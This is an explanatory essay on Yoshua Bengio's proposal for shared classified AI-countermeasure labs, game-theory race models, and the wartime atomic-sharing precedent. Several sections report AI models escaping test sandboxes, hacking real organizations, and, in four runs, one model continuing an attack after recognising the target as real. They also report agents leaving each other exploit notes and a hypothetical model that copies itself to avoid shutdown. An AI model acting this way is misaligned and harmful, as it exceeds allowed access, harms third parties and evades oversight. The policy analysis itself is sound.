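# Can states share classified AI safety and defense research without driving a race?

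## The proposal for multilateral classified AI labs

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Researchers publish much of this work so that anyone can check it and build on it. Some think that research on how to detect, contain or defeat an AI system that has already escaped human control should stay secret. A single country probably could not mount such a defense, so they propose that governments share the secret work, roughly as allies share intelligence. The worry is that outsiders will see this shared research as an attempt to build the most powerful AI first, and will hurry to keep up.

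The leading advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. In 2023 he urged governments to regulate AI and to fund research on both AI safety and countermeasures in case regulation and safety research fail. He set out who should do the countermeasure research and under what rules in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*.

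### The threat

Bengio calls the threat rogue AI. The term covers AI systems that pursue harmful goals outside human control and systems that someone has deliberately given such goals. Examples include a program that a terrorist group directs to design a bioweapon, and a company's model that acquires the goal of staying switched on and copies itself to other machines to avoid shutdown.

Bengio gives several reasons not to rely on laws against building dangerous AI. Some countries will have weak laws or none, competing companies and armies will skimp on safety, criminals will ignore the rules, and regulators may act too late because nobody yet knows how best to measure the danger. He adds that even the tiniest probability of human extinction is unacceptable. That last argument would also rule out the labs, because a lab that builds very powerful defensive AI has some small probability of causing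 the catastrophe itself, as Bengio acknowledges. The case for the labs therefore has to rest on a comparison of the two risks.

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies disclosed within three weeks that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. OpenAI was first, reporting on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports break-ins at three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left them connected. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook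 private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta made the third disclosure, after a similar setup error. Meanwhile, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on.

None of these models clearly meets the definition of a rogue AI. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models were trying to complete a hacking exercise, and for most of each run they treated real companies as part of it. (Anthropic was judging its own products, and it was in talks with an outside evaluator, METR, about a review.) But in four runs, one model continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Nolan summarizes a talk in which two OpenAI researchers said the company's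 agents had been leaving each other notes in an internal software repository, which grew into a kind of message board for partial exploits and task assignments. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) called the year's incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". "Preview" seems right, because the models showed much of the skill that a rogue AI would need but not the motive.

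How the victims fared matters more for the case for countermeasures. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Ordinary defenses did better in another part of the same episode. A model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and the registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 machines had already run it.

### Countermeasures and ordinary safety research

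Bengio wants secrecy for only some of the research. In his *NAIAC written statement* (2023), sent to a US government advisory committee that August, he asked for heavy spending on open research into AI safety and, separately, on classified research into countermeasures.

Bengio's later work includes an example of the open kind. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he argues for a "Scientist AI", a system that helps people understand the world but is not an agent, meaning that it does not act on goals. The design is meant to keep the AI from going rogue, so a rival who copies it makes the world a little safer. An example of the secret kind is a method for finding a model that has copied itself onto thousands of hijacked computers and shutting down every copy before any of them can react. Publishing that method would show the next such model, or its owner, what to avoid.

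Bengio also wants Scientist AIs to monitor other AI systems that might misbehave, and a monitor's blind spots are worth hiding from the systems it monitors. One research program can therefore produce both results that should be kept secret and results that need not be, and somebody has to sort them item by item.

### How the network would work

Bengio's essay gives two arguments for secrecy. The first is that an attacker who can study a defense can design a way around it, and a rogue AI with internet access could study everything posted there. The second is that defensive AIs have to be smarter than the rogue AIs they fight, and rogue AIs will probably be built on the latest published research, so the defenders should not publish any discovery that makes AI more capable.

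The argument about keeping a research lead has held up less well than the first. The models in the 2026 incidents included unreleased ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were built on research those companies had not published. To outmatch a rogue AI from a leading company, the network would have to be ahead of the company itself, which is far more expensive than being ahead of published research. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew the opposite lesson about secrecy from the attack on his firm, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that safety "will be solved in the open".

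Bengio wants several labs, in several democracies, chiefly to avoid a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. If one lab created a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, while far ahead of the others, nothing could counter it. But if the labs had been sharing their progress, the rogue AI would face several friendly AIs that were at least as capable. Similarly, if one member country became a dictatorship, the others would have comparable AI power. Separate groups would also try different approaches and learn from each other, and many governments would have to install the defenses anyway because computer viruses cross borders.

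This part of the design depends on two assumptions. Each added lab makes an accident more likely, because it is another place where a rogue AI could start, but it also makes each accident less disastrous. Bengio assumes that the second effect is larger. He also assumes that AIs of equal ability can stop a rogue one. That holds if attack and defense are about equally hard, but equal ability is not enough if releasing an engineered virus is much easier than protecting a population from it.

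Bengio favors democracies because, he argues, authoritarian governments lack the checks that catch bad decisions and would put their own power ahead of everyone's safety. He is nearly as worried about power inside the democratic world, where a few people in charge of superhuman AI would hold more of it than anyone in history. Bengio (2024) raised this concern again in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, asking, "Who will control this great power and to what ends?" In his statement to the advisory committee, he suggested "maybe Five Eyes" as members, referring to the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The researcher Haydn Belfield has also argued for a partnership of allies.

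The labs would be nonprofits, independent of any government, though governments would provide most of their funding. Bengio distrusts both investors and governments as funders. Investors want growing sales, so a commercial lab would keep its best discoveries from the other labs and avoid the safest designs when those sell badly. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer than one that can, but it has fewer uses. Governments would be tempted to use the results against other countries or their opponents at home. He proposes that the member states negotiate the funding jointly and agree to rule out such uses. The labs would still work closely with each member's national-security agencies, which know the threats and would have to put the defenses in place.

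The network's rules would also forbid the labs from using AI to achieve military or economic dominance because, as Bengio argued in 2023, seeking dominance would stimulate an arms race. A multilateral umbrella organization would enforce this rule, coordinate the labs, set safety standards for all of them, and perhaps pool their computing power and part of their money. It would work with a globally representative body that sets safety rules for every country, including nondemocratic ones, and it would be linked to an institution such as the United Nations so that a few rich countries did not end up with all the power.

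Bengio thinks it quite likely that the network should share some of its safety methods with all countries, and he wants harmless by-products, in medicine for instance, to go to universities and companies. He leaves open who would decide what to share and with whom. In his website summary of the plan, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he said that it hinges on avoiding a single point of failure, avoiding too much concentration of power, and strong democratic governance, and he did not list secrecy among these conditions.

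### What "classified" means

In the essay, Bengio writes of keeping methods confidential, which any company can do. In his statement to the committee, he uses the word "classified". Only a state can classify information, which means restricting it by law to people whom the state has cleared and who need it for their work. The state grants clearance after investigating a person's background. In the United States, officials mark classified information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do to national security, and a person who discloses it can go to prison. When states share secrets, they usually apply originator control, under which a state that receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the state it came from. Suppose that a Canadian lab improves a detection method that relies on a British secret. Canada cannot give the improved version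 to Australia until Britain agrees, and if Australian researchers build on it, the next transfer may need the consent of both Britain and Canada. Clearance also limits the independence that the labs are supposed to have, because a government that controls clearances has a say in whom they employ.

### What Bengio has kept and changed

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, warns of destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs, as he did in his 2023 essay. But his emphasis has moved from a coalition of democracies to the whole world. He now wants governments to manage the most powerful AI as a global public good, economists' term for something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it.

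Bengio took the same position before the UN Security Council in September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licenses for the most advanced AI, a common definition of AI incidents with a shared system for reporting them, and joint work on AI that is safe by design. He did not mention secret labs. This is weak evidence that he has given them up, because China and Russia are permanent members of the council, which makes it an unlikely place to promote a secret network of democracies. His global emphasis is also not entirely new. The first step he recommended to the US committee in 2023 was to open talks with China to agree on common safety standards and a promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other.

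A version of one part of the 2023 plan now exists. Bengio founded a nonprofit lab, LawZero, in 2025, and in September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million. A nonprofit with money from two democracies is close to what he described, but LawZero is one lab rather than a network. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (AFP, 2026) describes its purpose as building advanced AI that is trustworthy and safe, which is ordinary safety research rather than work on countermeasures.

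### How sharing could feed a race or calm one

Here, a race means competitors speeding up or cutting back on safety because each expects another to get ahead. The companies that build advanced AI say they are caught in one. Bengio told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature: it is the product of choices". If he is right, sharing classified research could ease the race or intensify it, depending on how it changes those choices.

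Sharing could feed a race in four ways. The first is spillover, where safety research also makes AI systems more capable. This is normally an unwanted side effect, but Bengio's design comes close to requiring it. The defensive AIs have to be more capable than the rogue ones, and he lists advances in AI capabilities among what the labs would share. If the network succeeded as he intends, it would be running some of the most capable AI in existence.

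Each lab that joins the network adds another place where shared secrets can leak to outsiders through spying, theft or carelessness. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year. If ten labs hold the same secrets and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. An outsider who gets the defensive methods learns how to evade them, and one who gets the capabilities research catches up, so the network has to work faster to stay ahead.

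Even if nothing is stolen, outsiders may build faster because they fear what a secret joint program is for. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whichever state or coalition first fields a decisive AI threatens all the others. The rule against seeking dominance is meant to prevent such fears, but the Chinese government has little reason to trust the rule if it cannot check whether the labs follow it, and greater secrecy makes checking harder.

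Another concern is risk compensation, in which people take more risks with a dangerous technology because someone has made it safer. Economists have long argued over whether drivers who wear seat belts drive faster. Similarly, a government that believes it can shut down any runaway model might allow companies to release models it would otherwise have held back.

Sharing could also calm a race in two ways. Partners who receive the results may not need their own programs, which leaves fewer competitors, and members may compete less with each other. Bengio's version would avoid rivalry among members, but it deliberately gives up part of the first benefit because he wants each member to hold comparable AI power as insurance against the others. The number of advanced labs might well go up.

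The network may also reduce rivals' fears. A country that has received good safety methods is less likely to let a rogue AI loose on its neighbors, and one that has seen enough of the network's work to believe it is defensive has less reason to hurry. Bengio proposes a global standards body and wants to give some methods to every country, and both measures would help here. They would reassure a rival about the research the network shares, but much less about the defensive AIs, which the labs would keep secret and which the rival would most want to inspect.

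## What models of technology races say about sharing

Whether sharing drives a race depends on how rivals respond to one another. Economists and political scientists study such responses with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers can use a race model to work out when sharing would raise the risk, given assumptions that anyone can inspect, but they cannot use it to predict what the United States or China will do.

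### A race between two teams

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. *Racing to the Precipice* describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster for everyone, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

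Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

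s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can raise its safety level to D/e without tempting the laggard to overtake it, so it chooses D/e, capped at 1. This matches the formula in the paper.

At e = 0.8 and D = 0.4, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard would drop its own level to just under 0.2, because a 20 percent chance of a safe victory is better than conceding, which is worth only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

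This result depends on the assumptions that the team with the higher score always wins, so luck plays no part, and that each team's capability is fixed, so no team works harder out of fear.

### Sharing with a friend and leaking to a rival

Suppose a leak narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 87.5 percent. The risk rises because the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead, even if the laggard does not use the stolen research recklessly.

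With a friendlier competitor, at e = 0.2, a gap of 0.1 still allows a safety level of 0.5, which partly supports sharing with friends. But at the original gap of 0.4, the friend would have posed no threat and the leader could have taken full precautions, so sharing with a friend who keeps racing still lowers the safety level.

Sharing raises the leader's safety level in this model if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. If both fall by three quarters, with the gap going from 0.4 to 0.1 and enmity from 0.8 to 0.2, the safety level stays at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, but they have no equation for how much a shared discovery reduces it, and it is hard to see how anyone would estimate one.

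An ally that gives up its own program leaves the race. If the pooled work also widens the leader's gap over a hostile outsider from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This is the best case for a network of allies, and it depends on the outsider not becoming alarmed and speeding up. The model leaves out that reaction because it treats capabilities as fixed.

Safety research with no spillover would not change the gap between the teams, but it would let them take precautions with less loss of speed. The paper does not cover this case, but a small change to its scoring rule does. If precautions slow both teams half as much, the leader's safety level doubles, from 0.125 to 0.25 in the leak example. If only the leader has the better method, its safety level rises to about 0.33, because losing less speed also lengthens its lead. This is a reason to withhold even harmless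 safety research from a bitter rival, but a weak one, because it assumes that the laggard never wins and so its precautions never matter.

States could also share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule that the winning firm must give part of its profits to good causes the losers also value. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and each firm values donated profits 80 percent as much as profits it keeps, with a disaster worth zero. Effective enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and at a gap of 0.1 the winner's safety level rises from 0.125 to 0.225. But as Bova, Müller and Harack acknowledge, a firm or state powerful enough to win such a race may be powerful enough to break its promise.

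### What rivals know about each other

Partners who share research also learn how advanced the others are, and a leak can tell an outsider the same thing. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability (including its own), each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everything. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, which they call µ. When µ is high, ability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

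| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only add danger to a victory it would have had anyway. In these examples, that uncertainty is enough to make both teams take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead.

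The paper's abstract presents more information as more dangerous, but the right-hand column shows an exception, which the paper acknowledges. When enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Partners in a network would be closer to this case than the United States and China are.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With the settings in the middle column, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 percent when the teams have full information, and from 0 to 60 percent when they have none. Bengio's network could count as one team, because its members would share their progress, or as several, because each would be strong enough to leave and race on its own.

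In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. Two states still trade safety for performance, but a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a lead counts. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the original one. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent.

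In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, a race in which rivals know each other's capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own, as long as m is below about 6. Cutting corners gains a rival little when luck matters, and a rival that can see it is far behind stops trying. When m is higher, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because close rivals discover that they are close.

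Nobody can measure m for AI. The paper suggests it is low early in a field, when researchers are searching for any approach that works, and high once the path is clear. The surveys it cited put human-level AI decades away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that many people now expect it within ten years. If this means the path has become clearer, the model's warning about close rivals applies more strongly than it did in 2023.

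Secrecy can also do harm in the model, by leading a country to overestimate its rival and race harder. The missile race of the 1950s is the example given. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force privately concluded that the United States was far behind, and the country hurried to build missiles. By 1961 Washington had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A rival guessing at the contents of a secret AI network could make the same mistake. Sputnik, the first satellite, is the opposite case, in which accurate information sped up a race. It showed Washington in 1957 that the Soviet program was ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. Both cases were chosen because they fit the model, so they illustrate it but do not test it.

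In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's carelessness can cause one, which bears directly on a network of several labs. Both states take fewer precautions in this version, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. At enmity 0.9, with the two states contributing equally to the danger and neither knowing its own or the other's capabilities, the formula gives precautions 45 percent lower than in the basic version, unless precautions there were already at their maximum. Common safety standards for all the labs, which Bengio also proposes, would remedy this problem.

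### When better safety research raises the risk

In the models described so far, a state chooses how careful to be but not how dangerous a version of the technology to use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) gives states that choice and finds that risk compensation can outweigh the direct benefit of safer technology.

Two states learn about a technology over many rounds, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state at the lowest level has only one version to deploy. Deploying the more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and wins without risk, so waiting is attractive as long as the other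 state also waits.

The authors work through examples in which one state starts a level ahead, each state has a 25 percent chance of learning more in each round, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk per attempt. Solving the model with their settings gives the following totals, on the assumption that the rivals settle on the safest equilibrium available:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
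|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At the lower enmity, both states wait when the risk is 22 percent, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Once safety research has cut the risk to 16 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the total risk quadruples. Even at 6 percent, the total risk is higher than it was at 22 percent. At the higher enmity, the states already deploy this way at 22 percent, so safer technology lowers the total risk.

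Contrary to the usual intuition about whom to share with, safety research reduces the danger from a bitter rival that is already being reckless, but a modest safety improvement can tempt a cautious competitor to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back modest improvements until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less potent version of the technology safer so that states prefer it.

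The result depends on states that are holding back to begin with. A countermeasure for shutting down runaway models would have this perverse effect only if fear of runaway models was keeping someone from deploying them. (How states behaved when they received safer nuclear technology is a question for the historical record.)

The same draft differs from Armstrong and colleagues' older model on leaks. In the older model, narrowing the gap between two rivals never makes a race safer. In the draft's model it can, because a laggard that hates to lose will gamble on a crude but workable version of the technology, but becomes more careful if it catches up. A laggard with no realistic chance gives up, so the worst leak is one that makes such a laggard capable but still leaves it behind.

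The disagreement is over what the laggard gains when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues assume that it gains understanding, which lets it reach the same performance more safely, while Armstrong and colleagues assume that it gains only speed. A thief who copies the files of a trained AI model gets a working system but not its developers' knowledge of where it fails, so for that kind of theft the older assumption, that of Armstrong and colleagues, seems closer to the truth. A state that shares its research deliberately can pass on that knowledge too.

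*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, models a deal in which the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Money would not work as well, because a leader making ongoing payments would stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and a laggard paid in a lump sum could go back to racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, and this threat sustains the deal even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

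When the stakes are high, though, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. It also involves giving a rival real capabilities. Bengio's idea of offering every country some safety methods for nothing in return is a different policy, and this model provides no support for it.

### The security dilemma

A state may also arm because it cannot tell what its neighbor's preparations are for. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Steps that a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, they respond, and everyone ends up worse off even though no one wanted to attack. In his classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables.

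The danger depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. When defense has the advantage, a state can protect itself without threatening others much, and it can safely wait to see what they do. Waiting is dangerous when attack has the advantage. If defensive preparations are distinguishable, they can also reveal a state's intentions. A state that builds only fortresses shows that its intentions are peaceful, because fortresses can't be used to invade, whereas tanks can be used for either attack or defense. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and weapons can serve either purpose, and lowest when defense has the advantage and weapons are visibly defensive.

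Under Jervis's variables, whether an AI network alarms outsiders depends on the particular research it shares. A method that only detects runaway models would frighten an outsider less than a defensive AI that can break into hijacked computers, because that AI could also break into the outsider's computers. Whether AI defense can be distinguished from offense at all is a technical question that depends on what each piece of research reveals.

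Rendall and colleagues apply the security dilemma to AI and find little reassurance in either variable. AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and the available measurements of its abilities are unreliable. Some analysts expect it to favor attackers, for instance by helping them design biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines. But Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent AI. States can be afraid even while this disagreement is unresolved.

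The same paper argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If so, a secret network of democracies might help start a race that is not fully under way, which would be worse than intensifying an existing one.

### The case that restraint pays

Several writers argue that even purely selfish states would do better to hold back from racing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) calls mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad a loss of control over AI would have to be for restraint to be rational.

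In their model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of experts. The key parameter, C, measures how bad losing control would be relative to the value of a safe victory. Armstrong and colleagues treated a disaster as no worse than a hated rival's victory, but here C can be much larger, because extinction is worse than losing the race.

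With equal rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and fairly little uncertainty, the equations give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state prefers to do what its rival does, so racing and pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If the prize is only 70 percent winner-takes-all, the first threshold falls to about 0.8, which is another argument for sharing the benefits of AI.

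Sharing countermeasures can instead encourage racing. Suppose that a new defense cut the risk of racing from 15 to 5 percent and changed nothing else in the model. Racing against a rival that has paused would become more attractive, and a mutual pause would hold only if C were above about 6.8. The defense would make states that were going to race anyway much safer, but it might prevent a pause between states that were close to agreeing on one. Stafford and colleagues found the same split between reckless and cautious rivals.

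The model's case for restraint is weaker than it looks because of how it defines a pause. Two states that both pause keep their usual chance of reaching superintelligence first, and they reach it without risk. A real moratorium would require them to give up or postpone superintelligence, which they would find harder to accept. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The model covers a single decision instead of a long competition, includes only two states, and treats each government as one person with no elections to win. They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, but most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

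Even if the argument is right, restraint requires a way for each side to know that the other is holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this without trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, sees a different obstacle in that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This is a problem for using the original race model as a guide to policy, because the race in that model is safest when the leader is so far ahead that its rival has no hope of catching up.

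### How people play the game

All these models assume that players work out their best move. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a race game on human volunteers, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with those of language models playing by the same rules.

Two players act as AI companies. In each round they simultaneously choose safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns more immediately. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead when it ends wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything. The chance of that loss is the share of rounds the winner played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who played unsafely half the time has a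 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faces no such risk, so the game leaves out the shared disaster that matters most in the models above.

The study's theoretical benchmark, which assumes that successful strategies spread through a population of players, predicts that unsafe play falls from 98 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent to 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Human players showed no clear difference between those two conditions, which is a reason not to read much into exact thresholds, including the ones in this section.

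Players tended to make an unsafe move after their opponent had just made one, and they also took more risks when they were behind. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and governments may behave differently from laboratory volunteers. Still, the results suggest that visible haste can spread between competitors, and perhaps that visible restraint can too.

The language models differed from people and from each other. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano 17 percent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and Google's Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but did not reproduce the variety of human strategies. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked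 out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the same rules were presented in different stories, its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third. A government that asked such a model how a rival would react to a secret network might therefore get a different answer by rewording the question.

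## How Britain and the United States shared atomic secrets

Race models depend on quantities that nobody can measure, such as the enmity between two governments, so it helps to look at how allies have shared a dangerous technology. The closest precedent for Bengio's network is the secret American, British and Canadian project to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The three countries faced the same questions about whom to admit, what to tell them and what to do about spies, although they were building a weapon rather than a defense.

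### Pooling the work

In September 1940, a British delegation under the scientist Henry Tizard arrived in Washington with some of Britain's most valuable military secrets. The United States was still neutral, and Britain needed American factories. Tizard's team demanded nothing in return before handing over the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact, accurate radar possible. The team also told American physicists about British research on uranium.

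In 1940 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic research. That year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not the tons others had assumed. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that a bomb could be ready in two or three years. American scientists received the report that summer and President Roosevelt heard about it in October, according to the Stanford historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). Roosevelt then proposed a joint effort, but the British thought they were in the lead and were slow to answer.

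By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British and no longer needed much help. In January 1943 the Americans limited the exchange to information that Britain could use in the current war. Britain was not going to build bomb plants during the war, so it lost access to most of the work on production and design. American officials suspected that the British wanted the knowledge for their postwar industry. Churchill complained to Roosevelt for months, and the two settled the matter at a conference in Quebec that August.

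In the agreement reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. They could pass information to third parties only by mutual consent. This rule was stricter than modern originator control, because it covered a country's own discoveries as well as its partner's. Churchill also gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

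Even then, the allies limited what they shared. Scientists in the two countries could exchange information freely if they worked on the same part of the problem. Sharing information about building and running large plants required a special arrangement, which a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve.

Britain largely shut down its own project, and its leading atomic scientists moved to North America. About two dozen joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and others worked at a joint laboratory in Montreal. This arrangement matched the best case for sharing in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. It lasted about two years.

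### The break

Roosevelt and Churchill tried to extend the partnership into peacetime. Their September 1944 note, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), promised full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" after Japan's defeat, until both countries agreed to end it. "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. Roosevelt died the following April, and his successors could not find the American copy, apparently because someone had taken the code name literally and filed the note with naval papers.

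In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department official Arneson, describes how differently Truman and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, read it. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help with its reactors. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

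The Americans had other reasons to hold back. Plutonium plants in Britain would be exposed to attack in a war. A new agreement would also have to be registered with the United Nations, where governments were about to negotiate international control of atomic energy, and the American members of the committee would do nothing that might compromise those talks. Bengio's plan also pairs a secret network with a global body, and in 1946 the pursuit of international control became an argument against sharing secrets.

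In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory who had given uranium samples to Soviet agents. The story broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating how to control atomic energy at home, and helped those who wanted strict secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, barred the government from sharing most atomic information with any other country, including allies.

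Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised when they voted on the law that broke the Quebec Agreement. The congressional committee on atomic energy first heard of the agreement in May 1947, according to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, and was outraged to learn that Britain had a veto over the American use of the bomb. Secrecy had protected the agreement during the war, but it also meant that the agreement had few defenders when legislators wrote the law.

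Britain still had uranium ore to trade. Since July 1946 it had received half of all newly available ore, far more than it could use, while the American program ran short. In January 1948 the partners replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain lost its veto, and the United States got most of the new ore from then on. In return, the partners continued to exchange information in nine areas of research, though Arneson admits that the 1946 act made the Americans stingier than the British would have liked.

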